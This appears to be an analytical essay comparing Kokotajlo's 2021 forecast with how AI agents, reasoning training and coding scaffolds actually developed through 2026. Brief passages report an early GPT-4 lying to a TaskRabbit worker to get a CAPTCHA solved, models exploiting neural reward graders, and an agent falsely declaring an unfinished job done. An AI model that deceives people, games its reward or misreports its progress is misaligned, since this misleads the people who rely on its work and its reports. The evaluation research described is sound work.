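WebArena also provides the best 2023 evidence for Kokotajlo's claim about impressive but undependable bureaucracies. Zhou and colleagues generated many of their tasks from templates, changing only the details. GPT-4 succeeded on every version of the task for only four of 61 templates. An agent that could copy one project on the code-sharing site might fail when asked to copy all of a company's projects. The 2023 scores are hard to compare with those of 2026 because researchers found that many of the original tasks were impossible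 and have increasingly used a cleaned-up set of 165, as in *WebATLAS* (2025).

SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues at Princeton released in October 2023, uses 2,294 real problems from 12 Python projects. The model receives a bug report or feature request and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. The benchmark has no human score, but human programmers had already solved every problem. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved about 2 percent when a search program chose the files it read, and under 5 percent when it received the files that the human solution had changed. These first results are little evidence about loops, because each model wrote its whole answer in one go without running the code. By 2026, leading coding agents were solving most of the problems in a subset that people had checked for fairness.

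ARC Evals, the group now called METR, tested whether an agent could acquire money and computing power, copy itself and keep running, which was closer to what the alignment writers feared. Before GPT-4's release, the group had tested an early version that got a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA by pretending to have poor eyesight. The story became famous, though a researcher was carrying out the model's actions and giving it hints. In August 2023 ARC Evals reported on four simple agents, built on GPT-4 and Claude, and 12 tasks that ranged from finding a password in a computer's files to running a targeted phishing attack. The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made partial progress on some others. METR has since used much larger collections of tasks, which it grades by how long a skilled person would need to complete them.

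### Weak models, bad code or the wrong training

There are three obvious explanations for these agents' poor performance. GPT-4 and its rivals may not have been capable enough. The code that ran the models may have been bad. Or the models may have lacked practice, since their developers had trained them to continue text and answer people, but hardly at all to take a long series of actions and deal with the consequences.

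The most useful experiment for separating these got little attention at the time. In *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, Yang, Yue and He (2023) put different models into the same AutoGPT-style loop and tested them in two simulated environments. WebShop is a copy of an online shop with over a million Amazon products, where the agent has to buy an item that matches a description, such as a folding faux-leather storage box of a certain size. This is effectively a smart buyer test. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores. For comparison, the study included much smaller models that earlier researchers had trained to imitate good play in each environment.

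| Model | WebShop: correct purchases | ALFWorld: completed chores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in the loop | 24% | 48.5% |
| Claude in the loop | 14% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 in the loop | 12% | 7.5% |
| Vicuna in the loop | 0% | 0% |
| Small model trained for the task | 22.7% | 30.6% |

The strength of the model mattered, so AutoGPT's failures are hard to blame on its code alone. In ALFWorld, GPT-4 did more than six times as well as GPT-3.5 with the same code around it. Vicuna, a small open model, scored zero in WebShop because it couldn't produce replies in the required format.

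The code around the model also affected performance. Yang and colleagues got poor results until they added a few examples of how to use each tool. On GAIA's easiest questions, GPT-4 scored 30 percent with plugins that a person had selected and half that inside AutoGPT. *AutoGen* (2023), a paper by Microsoft researchers about their own rival framework, reports that they had trouble getting AutoGPT to follow the rules on a set of small browser tasks. AutoGPT's developers were optimistic about fixing such problems. In September 2023 they wrote that if an agent passed one of their test challenges between 30 and 80 percent of the time, minor changes to the prompt would probably raise its pass rate above 95 percent. One alignment writer guessed that better memory and self-management could bring agents to roughly human level, with perhaps ten times as many calls to the model.

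The 2023 results offer little support for that much optimism. Removing a harmful instruction in WebArena raised the score by less than three percentage points, and GPT-4 still scored only around 15 percent on GAIA and WebArena with the best setups anyone tried. Better code might have doubled AutoGPT's score on some tasks, but the agents would still have been far from dependable.

The small WebShop model's results suggest that training on a task can help. The model was tiny compared with GPT-4, but it had learned from recordings of people shopping in the same simulated store, and it did about as well. Their scores, 24 and 22.7 percent, differ by less than one purchase over 50 shopping tasks. When Yang and colleagues showed GPT-4 the small model's top five suggestions at each step, GPT-4's score rose to 32 percent. A random suggestion cut GPT-3.5's score in half, so the improvement probably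 came from what the small model had learned and not merely from having more options in the prompt.

This comparison isn't entirely fair to either side. The small model could take 100 steps and GPT-4 only 20. But the small model bought something every time, and more than three quarters of its purchases were wrong. GPT-4 bought something in 68 percent of the tasks and got about a third of those right. Most shoppers would prefer an agent that sometimes buys nothing. The small model's skill was also limited to one shop. Its score shows that practice can substitute for a great deal of general ability on a narrow task, but not that practice would make GPT-4 a good general agent.

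The 2023 evidence is strong that better models would help, fairly strong that better code would help a bit, and thin on whether training models to act would make the big difference Kokotajlo had predicted. A proper test of that prediction would keep the loop and the starting model the same and compare results before and after the training. AI companies later trained models on mathematics, coding and web research problems, as Kokotajlo told Collier, but they were improving the underlying models at the same time.

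## How models were trained to reason and act at length

Kokotajlo expected models' notes-to-self to turn into gibberish in 2024, even after fine-tuning. He predicted that developers would fix this in 2025 by training the whole system with reinforcement learning, and that this method's first big success would be at the board game Diplomacy.

### Notes without much training

Late in 2021, a few months after the forecast, Maxwell Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate results on a "scratchpad", mainly to work out what a program would do. The 2022 survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes this as a forerunner of chain-of-thought prompting.

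Chain-of-thought prompting needed no further training. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight solved problems in the prompt, with the reasoning written out. In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the examples in the prompt gave only answers, the model answered 27. When they included the reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT model and Google's largest PaLM model.

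As in EleutherAI's tests on GPT-3, the improvement seems to have come from the written steps themselves. Results barely improved when the model wrote a row of dots instead, or when it gave its reasoning after the answer.

Models below roughly 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical steps, and did worse than when they answered straight away. Wei and colleagues also read 50 wrong solutions by a larger model, Google's LaMDA. In 46 percent, the reasoning was nearly right, with an arithmetic slip or a missing step. The other 54 percent contained serious misreadings of the problem or stopped making sense, even though school maths problems take only a few sentences to solve.

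A chain of thought can't look anything up, so *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had PaLM alternate between thoughts and actions. The prompts contained a few example runs in which a person wrote a thought, chose an action such as a Wikipedia search, read the result and continued. In ALFWorld, the text game about household chores, PaLM completed 71 percent of the tasks with the best prompt, compared with 45 percent when the examples contained only actions. In WebShop, the simulated shop, it bought a fully correct product 40 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent without thoughts and 60 percent for expert human shoppers.

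Yao and colleagues also examined wrong answers to questions that required several Wikipedia searches. Nearly half came from bad reasoning, including cases where the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. AutoGPT users ran into the same problem six months later.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) concluded that the models depended on examples very similar to the task, and that alternating thoughts with actions wasn't the source of the method's gains. Small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, hurt performance in ALFWorld. This dependence could help explain why AutoGPT did so badly, since its standing prompt had no worked examples and its users could ask for anything.

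One ReAct experiment counts against Kokotajlo's phrase "even with fine-tuning". Yao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 runs that had ended in correct answers. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model did better than the 62-billion-parameter model did with any prompt they tested. They suggested adding reinforcement learning.

### Why imitation drifts

During ordinary training, a model predicts each token from text that somebody else wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. A small mistake makes that text less like the training data, which makes another mistake more likely. For example, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues wrote in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that once their model had sent a short or incoherent message, it was more likely to send another, because it imitated its own style.

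Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that language models were a dead end because their errors compound. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining the answer, a 300-token answer has a 74 percent chance of being right and a 3,000-token answer only 5 percent. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the model can never correct a mistake. People often make mistakes in long calculations and go back to fix them.

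People rarely leave their mistakes in the solutions they publish. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, points out that solutions written by people often omit checking and reflection. A model that imitates polished solutions therefore gets little training in detecting that its last step was wrong. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own text, including its mistakes. An attempt that goes wrong but is then corrected earns the same reward as one that was right throughout.

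### Rewarding one attempt among sixteen

DeepSeek published its version of this training, group relative policy optimization, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Suppose a model is asked what three $14 USB sticks cost after a 10 percent discount. It writes 16 separate attempts, choosing tokens with some randomness. A short program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is $37.80 and 0 otherwise. Suppose four attempts are right, and most of the others leave out the discount and answer $42.

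The next step is to calculate an "advantage" for each attempt, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

```
advantage A = (reward − mean reward of the group)
              / standard deviation of the group's rewards
```

The mean here is 4/16 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. For each token, it tries to increase this quantity:

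```
min( ρ·A,  clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )  −  β·D

ρ = the token's probability now
    / its probability when the model wrote the attempt
```

If ε is 0.2, making a token in a correct attempt more than 1.2 times as probable brings no further benefit, which limits how much a single lucky attempt can change the model. D measures how far the model has moved from an earlier version of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for this. Some later versions of the method, including the one in *AgentMath* (2025), drop the penalty to let the model explore more.

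The size of the advantage depends on how hard the model finds the question:

| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | none |

When only a few attempts at a question succeed, training strongly reinforces those attempts. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from comparing them, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) discards such groups of attempts. Developers therefore need questions that the model can already solve occasionally.

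The older standard method trained a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict from a half-finished answer how well it would turn out. DeepSeek did without this network by using the group's average reward as the baseline. Because only the final answer is rewarded, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If an attempt takes nine good steps and fails on the tenth, the update discourages all ten. Good steps appear more often in successful attempts, so these errors tend to average out, but only over a great many attempts.

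### What the training achieved

OpenAI was the first to show large gains from training of this kind, although it didn't publish its algorithm. It introduced the model o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* on 12 September 2024. On the AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high school students, o1 averaged 74 percent with one attempt per question, up from GPT-4o's 12 percent. According to OpenAI, o1 had learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the first wasn't working.

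Two graphs in the announcement plot o1's AIME accuracy, one against the amount of reinforcement learning and the other against the computation it used while answering. Accuracy rises steadily in both, but the horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each equal gain requires multiplying the computation again.

Code around the model still improved its results. On the AIME, a majority vote among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83 percent, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93 percent. OpenAI also entered a version with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, under a limit of 50 submissions per problem. Software chose which solutions to submit, partly by running tests that the model had written. The system scored 213 points, and OpenAI estimated that it would have scored 156 with randomly chosen submissions.

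DeepSeek's paper followed in January 2025 with much more detail. DeepSeek started with a base model of 671 billion parameters and rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. It gave the model no examples of human reasoning to imitate. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero and used further stages of training to produce the more readable R1.

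R1-Zero's answers also grew longer throughout training, reaching thousands of tokens for some problems, without instructions to do so. An intermediate version interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Part of the later growth came from a higher length limit. DeepSeek doubled the maximum from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, and both length and accuracy jumped.

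At 512 attempts per step, the run involved about 5.3 million attempts, far more than the hundred thousand crashes that the forecast's "true believers" wanted for self-driving cars.

The training built on abilities the base model already had. That model had been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, including some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, and could solve about one AIME problem in six. Scale probably also mattered. In early 2024, DeepSeek had applied nearly the same update to a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on maths, with answers limited to 1,024 tokens. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose only from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. The two experiments differ in too many ways to settle which of the forecast's explanations was right.

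Kokotajlo's prediction that notes-to-self would disappoint in 2024 held until September for mathematics and programming contests. He expected a remedy in 2025, and it came a few months early. His prediction held longer for work that required tools. In January 2025, R1 still couldn't use a search engine or a calculator, and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software tasks because checking each attempt took too long.

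He was half right about fine-tuning. Imitating human solutions hadn't been enough, but fine-tuning worked well once there were good examples of reasoning to imitate. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on text that R1 had helped to produce, and they became much better at reasoning without any reinforcement learning of their own.

R1-Zero produced a form of gibberish that he hadn't expected. Its notes were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, yet they led to correct answers. When DeepSeek rewarded the model for sticking to one language, its performance fell slightly.

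The new skills also carried over to some tasks better than others. ARC Prize, which runs a contest based on visual puzzles, found that o1's scores on the puzzles were modest compared with its results in mathematics. OpenAI's next model, o3, scored 75.7 percent on them in December 2024.

### From answers to actions

When the model is an agent, each attempt is a complete run of thoughts, commands and results. *AgentMath* compares several runs on the same maths problem and applies almost the same formula to them. Developers normally exclude the tools' output from the update, because the model didn't write it.

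The environment is much harder to build. For a maths question, an answer key is enough. To train a smart buyer, a developer would need a copy of an online shop that resets after every run, thousands of requests like "a 64 GB stick under $15, by Friday", and tools for searching, clicking and filling in forms. After each run, a program would check the shop's records to see what the agent had ordered. A coding environment might contain a copy of a software project, a bug report, a command line and hidden tests. Web research needs questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check.

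A check that omits a requirement can make an agent worse. If the program checks only the product's name and price, an agent that mistakenly orders the 32 GB version for $11.99 still gets the full reward, and training makes that mistake more common. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to grade reasoning because models learned to exploit them. It did use them to grade helpfulness, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because longer training risked the same exploitation.

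Meta's SWE-RL project avoided running slow software tests by rewarding a model for how closely its bug fix matched the text of the real one. This reward is quick to calculate, but it penalises a correct fix that is written differently from the original. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the resulting model solved 41 percent of the problems in the human-checked version of SWE-bench.

Companies began selling agents with this kind of training in 2025. OpenAI's Operator, released in January, used a web browser by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. Deep research followed in February and could spend half an hour searching the web and writing a report. Codex, an agent for programming, came out in May. OpenAI said it had trained deep research end to end on difficult browsing tasks, so that the model learned to plan a search and backtrack when it found nothing. Deep research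 answered about 67 percent of GAIA's questions correctly, compared with 15 percent for GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins in 2023. But deep research used a much stronger underlying model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

In the WebRL experiment of November 2024, Zehan Qi and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that could initially complete 4.8 percent of the tasks in the cleaned-up version of WebArena. After imitating recorded runs and then training with reinforcement learning, it completed 42.4 percent. GPT-4 Turbo, a far larger model, completed 17.6 percent. This is good evidence that practice can greatly improve an agent's performance, at least on websites like the ones it practised on. It doesn't show how well the agent would cope with an unfamiliar online shop.

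More recent training teaches models to do work that the scaffold used to do. In November 2025, OpenAI released a Codex model that it had trained to condense its own history and continue working. AutoGPT had relied on a database instead. The software company Cursor described similar training for its coding model Composer 1.5 in February 2026. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) separates the decision to call a tool from the execution of the call. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, to hand parts of a task to other agents.

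This is close to Kokotajlo's prediction that learned parts would replace hand-written prompting. But he pictured many separate networks inside a larger system, whereas most of these skills have ended up in one model.

### Diplomacy, three years early

In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, and they don't have to keep their promises. Meta AI (2022) announced a program called Cicero that November. It had played 40 anonymous online games against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8 percent, compared with their 12.4 percent, and it ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game.

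Cicero combined several specialised parts. One model used the board and the conversations to predict what each player would do. A planner then searched for moves that would do well against those predictions. It passed the planned moves to a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which wrote a message to suit them. If the plan was for Italy to enter Bulgaria with Austria's help, the message might be a request for Austria's support for the move. Finally, a series of filters was meant to remove messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or revealed too much. Before filtering, about one message in eight was inconsistent with the state of the board.

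Reinforcement learning trained only Cicero's planning component, through games that Cicero played against itself without conversation. Simulating the negotiations too would have taken an enormous amount of computation, according to Bakhtin and colleagues. The language model learned by imitating messages from about 40,000 human games. Cicero therefore had many learned components, like the systems that *What 2026 looks like* describes, but unlike them it was not trained as a whole.

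Kokotajlo did anticipate one difficulty, that a program that practised against other AIs might become too specialised in beating them. He imagined a popular new website where it could also play large numbers of people. Meta had already seen this problem in an earlier program, which was superhuman in a two-player version of the game but did poorly with several human players because it had learned habits that didn't fit theirs. Meta addressed it without such a website, by penalising Cicero during self-play for straying too far from recorded human behaviour.

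AI succeeded at Diplomacy early because the game didn't require a general agent. The rules define every legal move, software can simulate the results, and Meta had a large archive of human games. Turns lasted only five minutes, which probably made odd messages easier to overlook. A shopping assistant has none of these advantages. It can't simulate how every website will respond, and it has no complete list of allowed actions.

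Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* counts the Diplomacy date among the forecast's misses. After Cicero's release, Kokotajlo commented that the milestone had come sooner than he expected, but in a "less generalizeable way". That qualification is more important than the date, because the forecast expected the technology that mastered Diplomacy to make assistants work a year later, and Cicero's technology did not do that.

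Noam Brown, one of Cicero's creators, later worked on o1 at OpenAI. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* describes o1 as the most general combination so far of language models with the kind of reinforcement learning used in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program.

In 2026 Kokotajlo told Collier that he had expected research on language models to merge with research on the game-playing programs of the 2010s. It did, but he had taken the idea too literally and imagined that models would train on games. He said that choosing Diplomacy was "totally wrong" and that developers had instead built environments for mathematics, coding and web research. He had also predicted assistants that would play video games with their users, but he hadn't considered how expensive it would be for a model to process all the images, or how little extra revenue a company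 could expect.

This seems a fair account of the mechanism. A good result in coding is easy to check and worth money to a developer, while a good result in Diplomacy is worth very little. His account of the timing was more generous to himself. He told Collier he had predicted that good agents with their own computers would start to appear in 2025, but the essay's entry for that year is mainly about Diplomacy and better bureaucracies, and working assistants don't appear until the entry for 2026.

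Researchers still train language models to play games. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) used DeepSeek's update to train one to play Go. Such work is now a small branch of research, and the development of commercial assistants didn't depend on it.

### Learning while in use

In the forecast, developers in 2025 are also working out how to make bureaucracies better at "online learning", which means continuing to learn while in use. For example, if a smart buyer ordered the wrong size of USB stick and the user returned it, online learning would change the model's parameters so that it was less likely to repeat the mistake in another shop.

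Most assistants in 2026 don't work this way. They may save a note that the user wants 64 GB sticks and add it to later prompts, but the model's parameters stay the same until the developer releases a new version. The note can help the user with this purchase, but it doesn't make the model better at reading product pages.

Cursor has come closer with Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types. In September 2025 the company said it released updated versions several times a day, recorded which suggestions users accepted, and used those responses for more reinforcement learning. Each cycle took about two hours. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28 percent more often. This also fulfils part of the dream in the forecast's 2022 entry, of a working app that supplies data for training better models.

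Code suggestions are unusually suitable for this because users respond within seconds, and Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day. The developers of a shopping assistant might wait a week to learn that an order was wrong, and might never learn if the user didn't return it. Frequent updates leave less time to test each version, and a change that improves performance on one kind of task can damage it on another.

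Kokotajlo told Collier that online learning was one of the transitions in *AI 2027*, his later forecast, so he still placed it in the future. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a summary of an interview with him, reports that he doesn't consider its absence a fundamental obstacle, because companies will spend heavily on solving it once it holds them back. His 2021 prediction held up because he wrote only that people would be trying to improve online learning. Even the game-playing companions in his entry for 2026 don't learn continuously, and users instead download a new version every month.

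## Coding agents: how much the model and the scaffold each contribute

Kokotajlo expected companies in 2025 to employ experts who would design better bureaucracies. Coding is the best place to test this because programs can check much of the work automatically and researchers have run the same models in very different scaffolds.

### How a coding agent fixes a bug

Suppose an online shop sorts USB sticks by capacity, and a customer complains that the 128 GB stick comes before the 64 GB one. A programmer gives an agent the complaint and a copy of the shop's code. The model first chooses a command that searches the files for "sort". The scaffold runs the command and adds the results to the prompt. The model then opens a likely file and finds that the code compares capacities as text, which puts "128" before "64" because 1 comes before 6.

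The model writes a short script that reproduces the bug, changes the code to compare numbers, and runs the script again. Then it runs the project's existing tests. One fails, because a 1 TB drive now counts as 1 and comes first in the list. The model converts terabytes to gigabytes, and this time everything passes.

AutoGPT also worked in a loop, but it rarely got feedback as useful as a failed test, which shows the model that something is wrong, and often where, in time to fix it.

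OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how SWE-bench scores a fix. Each problem has two sets of tests, which the agent never sees. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other set checks that the fix hasn't broken anything else, so it passes on the original code and should still pass afterwards. A problem counts as solved only if every test in both sets passes.

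SWE-bench Lite is a selection of 300 of the 2,294 problems that is cheaper to run. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that became the standard test. Experienced programmers had first reviewed 1,699 of the original problems and removed those that seemed unfair.

### Four designs

The first SWE-bench scores, all under 5 percent, came from models run without a loop. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) put GPT-4 Turbo in a loop with tools designed for a language model. They argued that models are a new kind of computer user with their own needs.

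SWE-agent's file viewer showed 100 lines at a time. Its search command prompted the model for a narrower query if there were too many matches, and its editor rejected any change that broke the syntax. The scaffold also shortened older outputs to save space in the context window. With these tools, GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.5 percent of the full benchmark.

Yang and colleagues then removed or altered the tools one at a time and tested each version on SWE-bench Lite. The complete system solved 18 percent of the problems. It solved 15 percent without the syntax check, 12.7 percent with a viewer that showed entire files, and 11 percent with an ordinary command line in place of the special tools.

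A few months later, *Agentless* (2024) took the opposite approach. To test whether fixing software requires complex autonomous agents, it applied the smart buyer's design to programming, using a pipeline in which the model never chooses the next step. The model first picks suspicious files from a list of the project's files, then narrows the search to particular functions and lines. Next, it writes several possible fixes, and ordinary code runs tests on them and selects one.

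The pipeline solved 32 percent of SWE-bench Lite for 70 cents per problem and beat every open-source agent of the time. OpenAI used it to demonstrate the coding abilities of GPT-4o and o1. In mid-2024, then, the sort of bureaucracy Kokotajlo had described in his footnote was among the best ways to get working code from a language model.

Researchers tried many designs in between. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes several, including RepairAgent, which lets the model choose its actions but offers different tools at different stages of a repair. The forecast expected this trial and error, although university groups did much of it and they started before 2025.

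In July 2025 the SWE-agent team released mini-SWE-agent, which drops nearly everything that had made SWE-agent distinctive. Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, points out that its core loop is 100 lines long and its only tool is bash, a standard command line. In outline:

```
messages = [instructions, bug_report]

repeat until the model submits its work:
    reply   = model(messages)
    command = find_command(reply)
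    output  = run_in_bash(command)
    messages.add(reply, output)
```

This is simpler than AutoGPT's loop, with no memory database, menu of 20 commands or field for self-criticism. Yet with Claude Sonnet 4 it solved 65 percent of SWE-bench Verified. AutoGPT's users had blamed much of its failure on the code around GPT-4, but a model trained to act could do well with even less code.

Claude Code, which Anthropic introduced in February 2025, and OpenAI's Codex are commercial products built around the same loop. Much of the code they add to it handles things that SWE-bench doesn't test. They can ask the user before running a risky command, or run it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do less damage. They read a file of standing instructions from the project's programmers, such as which tests to run. They condense the history when the context window fills up, and they can pass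 parts of a job to other agents.

### Changing one thing at a time

A product's score reflects both its model and its scaffold. To separate them, researchers have to keep one the same and change the other.

Early models' scores depended heavily on the scaffold. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) notes that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7 percent, when a search program chose files for it to read, to 28.3 percent with an elaborate scaffold called CodeR.

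Researchers have also automated the search for better scaffolds. In May 2025, Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described the Darwin Gödel Machine, which begins with a simple coding agent and lets it edit its own scaffold. In each round, the program picks an agent from its collection, has it change its own code, and tests the new version on SWE-bench problems. Versions that still work join the collection, so an unpromising one can later lead to a better one. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stays the same throughout.

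After 80 rounds, the best scaffold solved 50 percent of the problems, up from 20 percent. It also helped models that were not used in the search. OpenAI's o3-mini, for instance, went from 23 to 33 percent. Human designers had already thought of many of the improvements, such as viewing only part of a file, or writing several solutions and choosing between them.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's search is a small version of Amp, Kokotajlo's thought experiment about evolving programs made of prompts. It produced a large improvement over 80 rounds, but it started from a weak scaffold, and much of what it found was already known.

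Two comparisons from February 2026 differ on how much the scaffold contributes. In one, LangChain kept GPT-5.2-Codex fixed and revised the scaffold for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks. The new scaffold included an instruction to check the work against the original request before stopping, a description of the working directory at the start, and a warning when the model kept editing the same file. The score rose from 52.8 to 66.5 percent. But LangChain had found these changes by studying failures on the same benchmark, so some of the gain may not carry over to other work.

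METR compared two commercial products, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex running GPT-5, with its own much plainer scaffolds on a collection of longer tasks. Neither product did significantly better.

Mini-SWE-agent is now the usual scaffold for comparing models. The SWE-bench website has a separate leaderboard where every model uses it, because the main leaderboard mixes simple loops with systems that make several attempts and review them. Vals AI, a company that tests models, has used mini-SWE-agent for many models from 2026. It is also the standard scaffold for DeepSWE, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

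| Kept the same | Changed | Benchmark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Files chosen by a search program → command line → SWE-agent | SWE-bench Lite | 2.7% → 11% → 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Simple scaffold → best scaffold from an automatic search | Part of SWE-bench Verified | 20% → 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | mini-SWE-agent → more elaborate scaffolds | SWE-bench Verified | 65% → about 70% |
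| GPT-5.2-Codex | LangChain's original scaffold → revised scaffold | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 52.8% → 66.5% |
| mini-SWE-agent | GPT-4o → Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-bench Verified | 21.6% → 65% |
| mini-SWE-agent | GPT-5.4 → Claude Opus 4.7 | SWE-bench Verified | 78.2% → 82% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Lowest-scoring → highest-scoring listed model | DeepSWE 1.1 | 42.2% → 79% |

The last row comes from LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, which lists 32 models. Its top score is less certain than the others because Meta reported it for its own model and the site has no record of the scaffold.

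More than half of GPT-4 Turbo's improvement came from being able to run commands, and the special interface added another seven points. With Claude Sonnet 4, elaborate scaffolds added only about five points over a bare command line. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 in the same loop tripled the score. Most of the progress after 2024 came from the models, at least on this benchmark.

The choice of model probably still matters, judging by the results on DeepSWE, even though the difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 is small. Strong models get similar scores on SWE-bench Verified partly because they have solved nearly everything in it that can be solved fairly. For the same reason, the benchmark can't show much improvement from a better scaffold.

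The model's and the scaffold's contributions also depend on each other, so these numbers shouldn't be turned into fixed shares, such as 80 percent model and 20 percent scaffold. A syntax check, for example, helps only if the model makes syntax errors. Developers also now train models inside particular scaffolds. When OpenAI trains a Codex model to condense its own history, the model gains the skill but can use it only if the scaffold lets it.

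### Will better models absorb the scaffold?

Noam Brown, who worked on Cicero and then on o1, argued in a 2025 podcast that scaffolds are mostly a crutch. He said developers had put a great deal of work into systems that called GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning, and that reasoning models then made much of that work unnecessary. He expected the same to happen to many of the scaffolds developers were still building.

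The move from SWE-agent to mini-SWE-agent is good evidence for his view, particularly because the same team built both. Anthropic's engineers describe a smaller example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too early as its context window filled up, so they wrote code that restarted it with an empty window and a summary of what it had done. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this, so they could remove the restarts.

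*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) also calls interfaces like SWE-agent's transitional, but for a different reason. It proposes redesigning software so that agents can use it directly. Scaffolds would then need fewer special tools even if models stopped improving.

The opposing view is that scaffolds matter most on long tasks, which SWE-bench barely tests. In a sample of 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the human solution changed about 17 lines of code on average. An agent can usually fix a bug of that size before its context window fills, so a scaffold that manages memory well has little chance to help.

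In November 2025 Anthropic reported that an agent asked to build a complete web application over many sessions tried to do everything at once and ran out of context space halfway through a feature. In later sessions, it sometimes looked at the finished parts and declared the whole job done. To address this, Anthropic had the first session write a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing. Each later session read the list and a progress file, built one feature, tested it as a user would, and saved the result.

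This is a bureaucracy in an old-fashioned sense, with forms to fill in and files to hand on. A better model may need less of it. But even a model that programmed perfectly would have no access to conversations outside its context window, and couldn't check whether a page displays properly without a way to open it.

Scaffolds also create ordinary engineering problems that better models don't remove. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey from November 2026, discusses Anthropic's Research feature, which searches the web and writes answers. When an answer was poor, the developers needed a record of the run to find which part of the system to change. Updates were also awkward because some agents would be in the middle of a task when one arrived.

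I think Brown is right about instructions that tell a model how to reason and tools that compensate for its clumsiness. Memory, permissions and independent checks are different, because they give the model information or impose limits that it can't supply for itself. LangChain's result suggests that they still helped a lot in early 2026, while METR's suggests that simple versions of them are often enough.

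Kokotajlo was therefore right that companies would employ people to design and tune these systems, but less right about how the designs would develop. He imagined increasingly elaborate structures, whereas the most successful pattern in coding has been one capable model with a command line. The experts have spent part of their time removing components that they or their colleagues had built.

### What the scores leave out

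By early 2026, the best reported score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9 percent, and progress had slowed. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by the benchmark itself. It picked 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced programmers reviewed each one. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the problems.

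Some tests were too narrow. In one problem, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the bug report, so an agent could fix the bug correctly and still fail because it chose a different name. Other tests were too broad. One bug report described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked the fixes for two other faults.

OpenAI's figure applies only to problems that o3 found difficult. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, and there may be more among the unaudited ones. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 percent. If those 82 problems were impossible, the highest fair score would be about 84 percent, which is very close to what many models now get.

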